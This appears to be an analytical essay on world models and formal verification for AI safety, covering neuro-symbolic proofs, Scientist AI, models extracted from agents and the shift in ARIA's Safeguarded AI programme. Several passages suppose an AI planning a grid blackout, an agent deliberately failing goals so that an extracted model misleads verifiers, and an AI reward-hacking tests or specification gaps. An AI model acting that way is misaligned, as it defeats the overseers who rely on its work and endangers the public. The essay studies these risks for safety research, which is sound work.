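Small models can do much better in a suitable setup. The June winner of ARC Prize's competition for open-source agents ran a small Qwen model that wrote and tested Python as it played. Its makers, Tufa Labs, found that their hand-built tools made it worse and that it did better when it improvised. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs also won the final round, with 72.56%. So the lesson of Rodionov's comparison, that being able to write code is useful but a structure imposed by somebody else can hinder the agent, may apply to weaker models too.

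The scores don't establish that stronger AI makes readable world models useless for planning, because an agent at 96% has only four points left to gain. The games are also small, follow fixed rules and let the agent try things with little penalty. In a harder environment, an explicit program might again make a large difference.

The scores show that giving a strong agent a readable model of a simple environment adds little to what it can soon learn for itself. This supports part of the case for formal models, since publishing one would then do little to help agents plan. For the same reason, withholding one would offer little protection.

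### When experiments are impossible

The kitchen result suggests the opposite. GPT-6 Astra was among the strongest models available, yet the source code more than doubled its score on the recordings with few successful examples. It could not experiment, so its ability did not make up for not knowing the rules. Stronger agents may even benefit more from the rules in such cases, because they can work out more of what the rules imply. In Rodionov's weakest setting, by contrast, the agent did no better with a program than with plain text.

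This matters because people often most want a safety proof in situations where nobody can experiment. An AI that intended to cause a blackout could not practise on the real grid without being noticed. It would find few recordings of blackouts to learn from, and a neural simulator trained on normal operation would probably predict them badly. An exact model of the grid's lines and switches would give it the precise conditions for success, as the source code did for Codex in the kitchen.

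Rare accidents were also the best reason to prefer a readable model to a learned simulator as evidence of safety, because a readable model can cover events that are missing from the recordings. That coverage helps a planner as much as a verifier, so the second and third premises conflict in the cases that matter most. As a detailed formal model's advantage over a simulator grows for proving that a disaster cannot happen, its advantage for planning one may grow too.

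The conflict is weaker for a coarse model. Codex succeeded in the kitchen because the code specified where each object had to be. A coarse model that gave only a wide range of possible positions would have helped it much less. None of these experiments tested such a model, so the planning benefit of the models that safety researchers most want to build is still unmeasured.

Ordinary users also differ from saboteurs because they usually have a model already or can let their machines practise. The results with free experimentation are therefore a better guide for them, and a formal model built for safety would probably add little to their planning. The learned simulator remains more useful when an agent has to learn from video or control its movements precisely, as in Dreamer 4's Minecraft or the walking tasks, and the third premise holds in those cases.

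## Where the two kinds of model run together

Many projects combine a model that people can read with a neural network that they can't. A formal program may call a network, a network may write formal theories, and an agent that was never given a world model may still contain one. In such cases, people can infer little from the labels "formal" and "learned" about how much of the system they can audit or how much it would help an agent plan.

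### Formal models that call a neural network

Suppose a driverless cart in a warehouse stops whenever a neural network detects a person in the camera picture. The engineers' world model is a short probabilistic program:

```
person    = sample(Bernoulli(0.1))     # is someone in the aisle?
missed    = sample(Bernoulli(0.001))   # does the network miss a person?
collision = person * missed            # the cart stops for anyone it detects
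```

A verifier can prove that the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 per trip. Anyone can read the program, but its second line states how often a neural network misses people, and reading the line does not show whether that rate is accurate. The engineers may have measured it with people who stood upright in daylight. If the night shift often kneels by the lower shelves, where the network misses one person in 20, the real risk is 1 in 200, even though every step of the proof is correct.

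The engineers might hope to prove the second line instead of measuring it. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides a proof about a program with a neural part into three steps:

1. The network has a certain mathematical property.
2. Any network with that property does its job correctly in the terms of the original problem.
3. Any component that does this job correctly makes the whole program safe.

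In the paper's example, one car follows another, and a network sets the follower's acceleration from the gap p and the closing speed v. The property for the first step is therefore short: if p > v²/(2B), the car must brake at least as hard as B. Specialised software can check this for every gap and speed. For the warehouse cart, the first step would need a formula for which pictures contain a person, and the cart uses a neural network because nobody has such a formula.

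Engineers can more easily prove that a network's answer is stable. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, tried this with pictures from a car's dashboard camera and two rules. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either brake or accelerate, never both. One network estimates the probability of a red light and of a car in front, and another chooses the action. A formula combines their outputs:

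P(rules satisfied) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

If the networks give 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.72. A picture counts as robust if the result stays above 0.5 for every possible change to its pixels up to a set amount per pixel.

| Largest change to any pixel | Pictures proved robust |
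|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture. Despite the 0%, the car might still obey the rules after such a change, because the method saves time by calculating cautious limits and so can fail to prove something true. Most of the looseness in these limits comes from the networks, since the rules need only a few additions and multiplications.

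Even a successful proof of this kind would establish little about real traffic lights. Suppose the light is red, but the first network assigns a probability of only 0.02 to a red light and 0.01 to a car in front, while the second network assigns 0.95 to accelerating. The formula then gives a 97% probability that the car is obeying the rules. A robustness proof would guarantee only that small changes to the picture would not change this wrong answer.

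Dalrymple and colleagues also consider using neural parts inside the safety specification for concepts such as "harm" that are hard to define by hand. They place a logical formula with uninterpreted neural parts at level 4 on their 0-to-7 scale for specifications. A planner that searches for any plan the specification accepts may then find one whose harm the network fails to detect. They warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a strong planner optimises against it.

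The detector network may be more valuable for planning than the three-line program, which contains no information about where people are. An agent could use the detector to avoid people or find them. An attacker with a copy could also search for clothing that keeps the detector from recognizing the wearer as a person.

### Neural networks that write theories

A formal model can also be the output of a neural network. At level 2 of the scale for world models, a network generates many causal models and implicitly gives each a probability of being right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, develop this idea into Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part generates theories, and another answers questions by approximating an average over them:

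P(harm) = sum over theories of (weight of the theory × P(harm) in that theory)

Suppose one theory gives a new chemical a 0.1% chance of causing harm and another gives it 50%. If the theories have weights of 98% and 2%, the combined estimate of harm is about 1.1%. If the network wrongly gives the second theory a weight of only 0.02%, the estimate falls to about 0.11%. Someone who read both theories would not find this error, because it is in the weights.

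In principle, people could check the relative weights of two theories, because each weight should be proportional to the theory's prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. But this calculation is often intractable, and it would not reveal a theory the network never generated. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the system's quick answers will generally remain uninterpretable, although users could ask for more detailed explanations.

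LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, has since worked out a safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version of it for a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. The Predictor's training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training error and C is how much training can increase that share. It argues that both are small because hiding a harmful plan would take many coordinated errors, but the argument still concerns networks that nobody can read.

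People can audit the explanations that accompany an answer and the ordinary code that decides whether to release it. They can also test whether the Predictor is consistent: its direct estimate for a statement X should equal the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over all possible explanations z. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models pass such a test without special training. Passing would not prove that the probabilities assigned to the explanations are right, since a system that gave the second theory a probability of 0.02% could still get 0.11% from both calculations.

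A more cautious system could keep a range of estimates of the probability of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes comparing the highest estimate with the safety limit to decide whether to deploy an answer, abstain or defer. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 4% and the limit is 1%, the system would not deploy the answer, even if the average were below 1%. This errs on the safe side only if the range contains the true value.

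The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues states that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to reach a goal, and carry out the most promising one. The readable theories could also help a planner. The 2025 paper uses the example of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code. AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated with those rules.

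### Simulators with physical quantities inside

A learned simulator usually compresses a picture into numbers that have no particular meaning. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, train some of these numbers to stand for quantities such as position, speed and angle. Equations of motion, which people write by hand, then predict how the quantities change. For a small racing car, one of the equations is

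new heading = heading + (v / L) × tan(steering angle) × time step

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. Training estimates L and teaches the network to read the car's state from pictures. Exact measurements are often unavailable, so the network learns from samples drawn from a rough range for each quantity. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining whatever information is available, from exact measurements to loose limits.

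Mao and colleagues tested their method on the racing car, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and Lunar Lander, using 60,000 recorded sequences for each. It predicted physical states up to 30 steps ahead more accurately than networks without built-in physics. It also estimated physical constants, such as the pole's mass, with low error where the true values were known.

Mao and colleagues also gave the model's reconstructed pictures to an existing controller. With the design they recommend and exact training labels, the controller chose the correct action 97.2% of the time for the pole and 91.5% for the lander. When the labels were ranges as wide as 10% of each quantity's possible values, these figures fell to 92.5% and 84.5%. They call the effect on the controller minimal, but a wrong action about one time in six could matter a good deal for a lander. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary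 simulator, so it does not measure how much the physical meaning reduces the controller's accuracy.

People can audit the equations. For example, the printed equations for Lunar Lander include engine thrust but have no term for gravity. This mistake may be only in the printed version, but someone who knows how landers move can notice it within minutes.

The constants are harder to audit than they look. The racing car's equations assume that the tyres never slip. If they do slip, training may partly compensate by setting L, which is labelled "distance between the axles", to a value that differs from the real distance.

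A safety proof would also need a limit on the errors of the network that turns pictures into positions. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines similar equations with such a limit for a one-tenth-scale racing car that navigates by laser. It applies conformal prediction to 2,000 recorded runs to calculate a separate error limit for each region of the car's possible states. A verifier then works out where the car could go if the errors stay within those limits. The result depends on the tyres gripping and on new runs resembling the recorded ones.

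The same physical knowledge helps a planner, which can search positions and speeds directly and rely on predictions further into the future. In these experiments, the more readable simulators were also more accurate, which counts against the third premise.

### World models recovered from agents

Developers might try to avoid world models by training an agent only through trial and error. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general agent will contain one anyway. Their theorem has these conditions:

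- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in order, or of a choice between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

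Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In this method, the agent chooses between two incompatible ways of succeeding. Suppose a robot cook can press a green button, and succeed if the igniter lights at most k times in 100 attempts, or a red button, and succeed if it lights more than k times. If the igniter works nine times in ten, a competent robot will choose red for a low k and green for a high one, and switch when k is near 90. An observer can estimate the igniter's probability of lighting from the switching point, without looking inside the robot.

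For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives the igniter's probability of 0.9 to within about 0.045. But if the gas knob sticks open one time in 1,000, the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. The theorem therefore does not require the robot to know whether the knob ever sticks. Guaranteeing an error below 0.0001 for the knob would take goals with about 222,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not have to learn about rare transitions, which often matter most for safety.

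They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the last condition, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state, and does not require the agents to be as general.

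Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

A verifier can still use its own world model, separate from the agent. But the theorem implies that withholding a world model cannot keep a general agent from acquiring one, much as GPT-6 Astra made its own models of unfamiliar games. Conversely, a planner can turn an accurate world model into an agent. Keeping agent and world model separate is more realistic when the agent is narrow or short-sighted, or when the model is coarse.

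Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to help make those agents safe. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when people would need it most. But a proof based on that model would depend on the agent's cooperation as well as its ability. An agent that deliberately failed at certain goals would violate the theorem's conditions, and the model extracted from it could be misleading.

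The extracted model would also be less informative than a causal diagram. It is a table of probabilities for states that somebody had to define beforehand, and it may not show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For the machine that shakes when its oil is thin, the table could predict the effects of the agent's usual actions without showing whether heat thins the oil.

### A neural "code world model"

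The phrase "code world model" has two meanings. Lehrach's agent wrote world models in Python, which people can read. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) uses the phrase for a neural network with 32 billion parameters that predicts what code will do.

The team trained CWM on records of running programs, including more than 120 million Python functions. Each record shows how the variables change from line to line. If `connected` is 1 and the next line is `gas_level = connected * 3`, the network learns to predict that `gas_level` will be 3. The training data also included three million recordings of AI agents working on software, showing their commands and the computer's responses.

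People can read a program and CWM's predictions about it, and can check a prediction by running the program, but they cannot read how the network made it. A proof about the program would have to rest on Python's exact rules, though CWM might help people decide where to look for a mistake. The function records also leave out global variables and effects outside the program. If a function deletes a file and returns 0, its record shows the 0 but not the deletion.

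The team built CWM to help agents write code. Given several attempts and a way to choose among them, it solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. The team also hopes to develop a "neural debugger" that could predict which inputs bring a program to any chosen state. A tester could plan with CWM in this way to find inputs that crash a program, and an attacker could do the same to find inputs that bypass a password check.

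### Four questions to ask of any world model

Four questions sort these projects better than their labels do: what must people trust, who can check it, how one-sided is the model, and can a planner query the model? A one-sided model errs only towards caution, as an over-approximation does. The last question applies to the whole system around the model. *Towards Safe World Models* includes in that system every component that makes, uses, acts on or updates predictions. The surrounding system matters for Scientist AI because a few lines of outside code could turn the Predictor's answers into actions.

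The first row of the table shows the purely formal model of a warehouse worker who can move at most 1.5 metres per second.

| World model | What must people trust? | Who can check it? | Is it one-sided? | What can a planner learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a worker's movement | The limit | Anyone who can time a worker | Yes | Where the worker cannot be |
| Program that calls a person detector | The detector's error rate | Readers can check the rules, but testers must measure the detector | Only if the assumed error rate is too high | Little from the program, more from the detector |
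| Scientist AI | The weights, and that no important theory is missing | Experts can check theories, but nobody can read the weights | Only if it uses a high enough estimate of harm | How likely an action is to succeed |
| Physically interpretable simulator | The equations, and the network that reads the pictures | Engineers can check the equations and test the network | No | Where objects will be many steps ahead |
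| Model recovered from an agent | The agent's ability and cooperation | Anyone who can observe the same environment | No | The common effects of each action |
| CWM | The network's predictions | Anyone who can run the program | No | What a command will probably do |

The questions also distinguish between models that have the same label. The aircraft model behind ACAS X and the limit on the worker's movement are both formal and readable, but a planner can use only the aircraft model to predict what is likely to happen next.

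## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme dealt with dual use

ARIA, the British research funder, had to decide which parts of a formal-verification project were safe to publish. In 2024 it planned to publish a modelling language and a proof checker but keep the AI that would use them inside a single secure institution. In 2025 it cancelled the secure part because it expected AI companies to develop the same abilities anyway, and moved the money into the open tools. The first plan dealt with misuse more directly than the current one, although the current focus on cybersecurity is a good choice on dual-use grounds.

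### The 2024 design

David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, thought the usual checks on AI systems gave too little assurance. He argued in ARIA's 2024 thesis that testers can ask a model only a finite number of questions, and that good answers to those reveal little about how it would answer others. He wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition.

His solution was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out what another AI agent's actions would cause and lets the agent act only within agreed limits. The programme had three parts:

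1. Mathematicians and programmers would build a language for world models and specifications, and a program to check proofs.
2. A machine-learning team would adapt the best available AI models to write world models with human experts, reason about them, find proofs and train controllers.
3. Other teams would try out the result in fields such as power grids, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

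For a power grid, AI assistants would help engineers describe the grid and its safety limits. A much more capable AI, too dangerous to release, would work inside a sealed computer system. Only a grid controller and a proof that it respects the limits would leave that system. If verification failed while the controller was running, a simpler backup would take over.

ARIA also wanted the controller to outperform existing ones. Dalrymple reasoned that a safe system benefits nobody if it is too weak to replace an unsafe one, so the machine-learning team had to show gains in performance as well as safety. In terms of the dual-use test, ARIA was deliberately trying to improve planning as well as verification.

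### Conditions on the £18m

ARIA set aside £18m of the £59m for machine learning and meant to give it all to one organisation based in Britain. The 2024 thesis left the organisation's legal form open, but the April 2025 call for proposals required a non-profit. In that call, ARIA gave dual use as one reason for its conditions, citing the "potential dual-use nature" of the abilities involved and "substantial misuse risks".

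The main danger the programme described was misuse of reliable AI, rather than planning uplift. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis described a recipe for AI that provably follows arbitrary specifications, including harmful ones. Greater reliability would reduce accidents but also make AI more useful to someone who intends harm. For example, the methods that prove a delivery drone will reach an address 999 times in 1,000 could prove the same of an armed drone.

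The non-profit therefore had to meet several conditions:

- Its board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity.
- It would review every release of papers, model weights or access, including releases to other teams in the programme.
- Its security would have to prevent leaks that nobody could reverse. The 2024 thesis extended this to most concrete ideas for algorithms.
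- It would have to find at least £3.6m from other funders.

For-profit companies and universities could not host the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. An AI company could set up an affiliated non-profit, but only with a separate board and legal structure. Applicants for the full award could write up to ten pages on their technical plans and up to 40 answering questions about the organisation. In an earlier notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, ARIA recommended trade secrets over patents for most inventions.

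ARIA took the opposite approach to the mathematical tools and wanted their code to be open source, partly to speed up adoption and partly so that countries could one day check certificates from each other's AI systems. It did not describe these tools as a misuse risk.

Yet the 2024 design already connected the two parts. The open software was to accept proofs from AI training programs and return counterexamples or error messages when a proof failed. Any outside laboratory could have connected its own training program to it. ARIA's security rules would have protected the non-profit's recipe but could not have stopped others from developing their own.

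### An agreement to use gatekeepers

One careful non-profit would achieve little if everyone else released powerful AI without a gatekeeper. Dalrymple hoped the programme would make an international agreement attractive enough to last, and he used game theory to explain how. Suppose two countries each choose whether to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers or to race ahead without them. With invented numbers, each country's payoff might be:

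| Its own choice | The other country uses gatekeepers | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Use gatekeepers | 8 | 2 |
| Race | 9 | 5 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, even though both would prefer the 8 they would get if both used gatekeepers. If better technology raises the 8 to 10, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a country does best to use gatekeepers as long as it expects the other to do so. An agreement can then hold because neither side gains by breaking it.

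In Dalrymple's model, the payoffs depend on how long the necessary research would take and how much of unrestricted AI's economic value gatekeepers would preserve in the meantime. He estimated that these are currently perceived as 30 years and 3%. He thought a successful programme could change that perception to 13 years and 6%, which would make the situation a stag hunt in his model.

In the forum discussion *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, one commenter doubted that people would willingly give up about 95% of AI's economic value and suspected that the plan would also need worldwide enforcement. The original poster was more hopeful and considered the plan the most credible alternative to scaling up current AI systems.

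Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had raised a problem closer to dual use in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. They thought AI could start to improve itself at roughly the point where it can publish at a leading machine-learning conference, and that writing a sufficiently detailed world model would take AI more capable than that. In their view, somebody would therefore have to build dangerous AI before using it to make AI safe, and only strong international coordination could prevent a runaway. They also credited the plan with addressing misuse as well as accidents, and with not leaving the world in an AI race if it fails.

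Under the original plan, developers would also have trained a planning agent such as MuZero inside the formal world model before verifying the agent. This makes it hard to present the plan as a case of verification without planning uplift.

Most critics in the discussion of the *Bold Plan* doubted that it would work. One found it implausible that a robot factory could be run in a provably safe way, and thought useful AI would have to manage at least that. A later reviewer praised Dalrymple's success in building coalitions but did not recommend such projects more strongly to policymakers, mainly because nobody had produced even a toy version based on a video game. Acceleration came up only briefly, in the exchange where Gabin Kolly answered that the formal models probably should not be public. The discussion is therefore better evidence about the plan's feasibility than about its side effects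 on capability.

### The change of plan

Applications for the £18m were due on 1 October 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published that November, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the selection. He had already thought he would more likely than not choose no team, because he expected many of the abilities needed to arrive soon "by default". Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he predicted, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had also exceeded expectations. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple quickly agreed. He did not mention dual use as a reason.

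At about the same time, ARIA separated all but a few of its theory teams from the main project and left them free to pursue their own ideas, according to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by a mathematician who knew many of the participants.

Dual use played a part in the next change, to the programme's applications. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to provide AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available, which ARIA concluded that progress had disproved. It dropped a planned call for projects on physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity, where it considered the need most urgent.

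Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, then took over as director (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). In the May 2026 thesis, she confirmed that the £18m had moved to the tools. She also judged a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and made helping society withstand dangerous AI the programme's aim. The table shows how access changed.

| Part of the system | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
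|---|---|---|
| Modelling language and proof checker | Open source | Open source, with more money |
| AI that writes models and finds proofs | Held by one secure institution | Whatever AI the teams can obtain |
| Models and products for particular users | Owned by their makers | Private where commercial or security reasons require it |

ARIA has since put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the funding call, teams work in eight-week cycles to write security-critical software and prove its main security properties, while a separate team attacks the results. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an announcement of the funding, invites applicants to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". Two years earlier, ARIA wanted strict confidentiality agreements and rules about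 which devices researchers could use.

Cybersecurity does well on the dual-use test. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power stations, water systems and air traffic control now use. It would block attackers without helping anyone plan how to run a power station, much as separating programs in HACMS protected a helicopter without improving its navigation.

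The tools for building the firewall favour defenders less clearly, because a counterexample from a failed proof can help an attacker exploit a flaw as well as help the owner fix it.

### Proof checkers as a training signal

Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's tools to train new models as well as to verify software. He said in the interview that the companies are eager for hard training tasks, and that ARIA would publish the tools so that the companies could "advance formal reasoning capabilities". Planning uplift does not measure this effect, because a company could train models with the tools and never use a world model to plan. A suitable measure would be training uplift, meaning how much more a model improves when trained with the tools than when trained on the best alternative tasks with the same computing power.

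Suppose a company is training an AI to write a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers. The company tests the function on three pairs: 2 and 5, 7 and 1, and 4 and 4. The AI can earn the reward with a program that just lists the three right answers. This is an example of reward hacking, where an AI collects the reward without doing the task.

With a proof checker, the AI has to submit its program together with a proof that, for all whole numbers a and b:

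- result ≥ a
- result ≥ b
- result = a or result = b

The list of three answers no longer works. In each round of training, the AI writes a program and a proof, and the checker accepts or rejects them, so nobody has to grade them. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the choices that led to an accepted proof.

In 2023, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* already proposed teaching a language model to guide a model checker's search. The language model would first imitate search rules written by people, then practise on new problems and receive a reward that shrinks the longer it takes to succeed. If, for illustration, the reward shrank by a tenth at every step, success would earn 0.59 after five steps and 0.12 after 20.

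There are two reasons to expect a safety benefit. First, an AI that learns to fool its tests may also cheat on work that nobody checks, and a proof checker gives it fewer chances to learn to cheat. Second, models that are better at proofs would reduce the work needed to produce guarantees, which could matter because seL4 took 20 person-years of work. Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win" because better models would also make the tools more valuable.

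But a proof checker only prevents cheating that violates the specification. If the company forgets the third condition, a program that ignores minus signs and adds the two numbers still satisfies the other two conditions for every a and b. It returns 7 for the pair 2 and 5, and the AI earns the full reward. Repeated training on specifications like this could teach an AI to look for gaps in them, which is a dangerous skill for an AI that a gatekeeper has to control.

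The capability benefit comes from the same features. A proof checker provides exact rewards at low cost, so a company can train on far more tasks than people could grade. A model that learns to write proofs may improve at programming and mathematics more generally, and it keeps that skill without the tools. Restricting access to particular world models would not limit this uplift.

Training of this kind could also improve planning. ARIA's original design included formal specifications for task success as well as safety, and ARIA lists energy dispatch, supply chains and research planning among possible uses for the current tools. A company could reward an AI for proving that its plan will probably reach a goal, which would give the AI practice at planning, with the formal world model used to check its plans.

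Dalrymple gave no measurements of either benefit. Researchers could get some by training two copies of an open model with equal computing power, one on ARIA's tasks and the other on ordinary programming tasks with tests. They could then compare how often each copy cheats when it has the chance, how well it writes proofs and programs, and how many exploitable flaws it finds in other software. If the copy trained on ARIA's tasks cheated less and wrote better proofs but was otherwise no more capable, the case for publishing the tools would be strong.

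### Would the abilities come anyway?

ARIA decided to stop funding machine learning on the grounds that companies will develop the abilities with or without its money. This is a convincing reason to save £18m. It also reduces the worry about misuse, because ARIA would have added little to a danger that was coming anyway. By the same reasoning, the cancelled work would have added little to safety.

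In its 2025 call, ARIA asked applicants to make this comparison. They had to measure existing tools as a baseline and predict how their results would change over two years because of their own work and because of general progress in AI.

The argument is stronger for code and proofs, which companies already have commercial reasons to make AI better at. The 2026 thesis's reading list includes two 2025 papers on reinforcement learning for formal mathematics. Companies have less reason to train AI to write world models that outsiders can audit, or to make its probabilities agree with those models. General progress may still produce these abilities, but METR's measurements show a trend in software tasks, which is only indirect evidence that it will.

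The cancellation also removed the safeguards attached to the funding. ARIA had excluded for-profit companies from hosting the work because it doubted their governance and security, but its programme now relies largely on AI made by such companies. The 2026 thesis therefore leaves open whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A non-profit with £18m could hardly have kept these abilities away from large companies, but it could have been one well-governed organisation that had them. The claim that the abilities would come "by default" does not account for that loss.

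The counterfactual argument creates a dilemma for the open tools. If companies would become just as good at formal reasoning without ARIA, training on its tools will not make their models much better at proofs, and most of the expected "win-win" disappears. If the tools do make a difference, they advance capability as well as safety.

Publishing ARIA's tools may mainly change when companies reach a given level of skill. Suppose they would reach it in 24 months, and the tools reduce this to 18. Attackers and defenders both get the skill six months early. The attackers could benefit first, because an attacker may need only one flaw, while defenders have to prove their software secure and then install it on every machine. After month 24, the head start is over unless it has also sped up later models, but verified software keeps protecting its users. Publishing the tools therefore looks worthwhile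 if organisations adopt the software, so ARIA's work on adoption is as important for dual use as its mathematics.

The argument's weight also depends on who makes it. A small funder can reasonably take the industry's direction as given, but a leading company helps decide it. If five companies each develop a dangerous ability because the other four will, each may be right about the others, but together they still make it happen. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in ARIA's own thesis.

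### Open and restricted access

Kolly wanted to keep formal world models private, while ARIA publishes its tools. These positions are compatible because a language for describing power grids does not reveal where any town's power lines run. A grid's owner can write a detailed model in the public language and keep it secret, so a saboteur who has only the tools must still find out about the grid.

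Learned simulators are harder to divide in this way, because their weights contain both the information learned in training and the ability to make predictions. Meta published the weights of V-JEPA 2 and CWM, and NVIDIA published those of Cosmos, so other people can plan with these models or retrain them. Google DeepMind at first offered Genie 3 only to a small group of academics and creators, and Waymo uses an adapted version to develop its own cars. Developers cannot recall published weights, but if they restrict access instead, they can monitor users and change their decision later.

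Restricting access makes it harder to use either kind of model for safety, but in different ways. Auditors need to read a formal model. Testers of a learned simulator mostly need to run it and compare its predictions with reality, which a company can allow without sharing the weights. For example, Waymo could let a regulator replay real drives in its simulator and measure the errors. The regulator could also use that access to plan, but only while Waymo allowed it.

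Formal models may eventually allow something similar. ARIA is interested in certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information, and points to zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing why. The owner of a power grid could then convince a regulator that no single line failure causes a blackout in its model, without revealing the grid's layout. The regulator would still need someone trustworthy to compare the secret model with the real grid, because the certificate could be valid even if the model left out a line.
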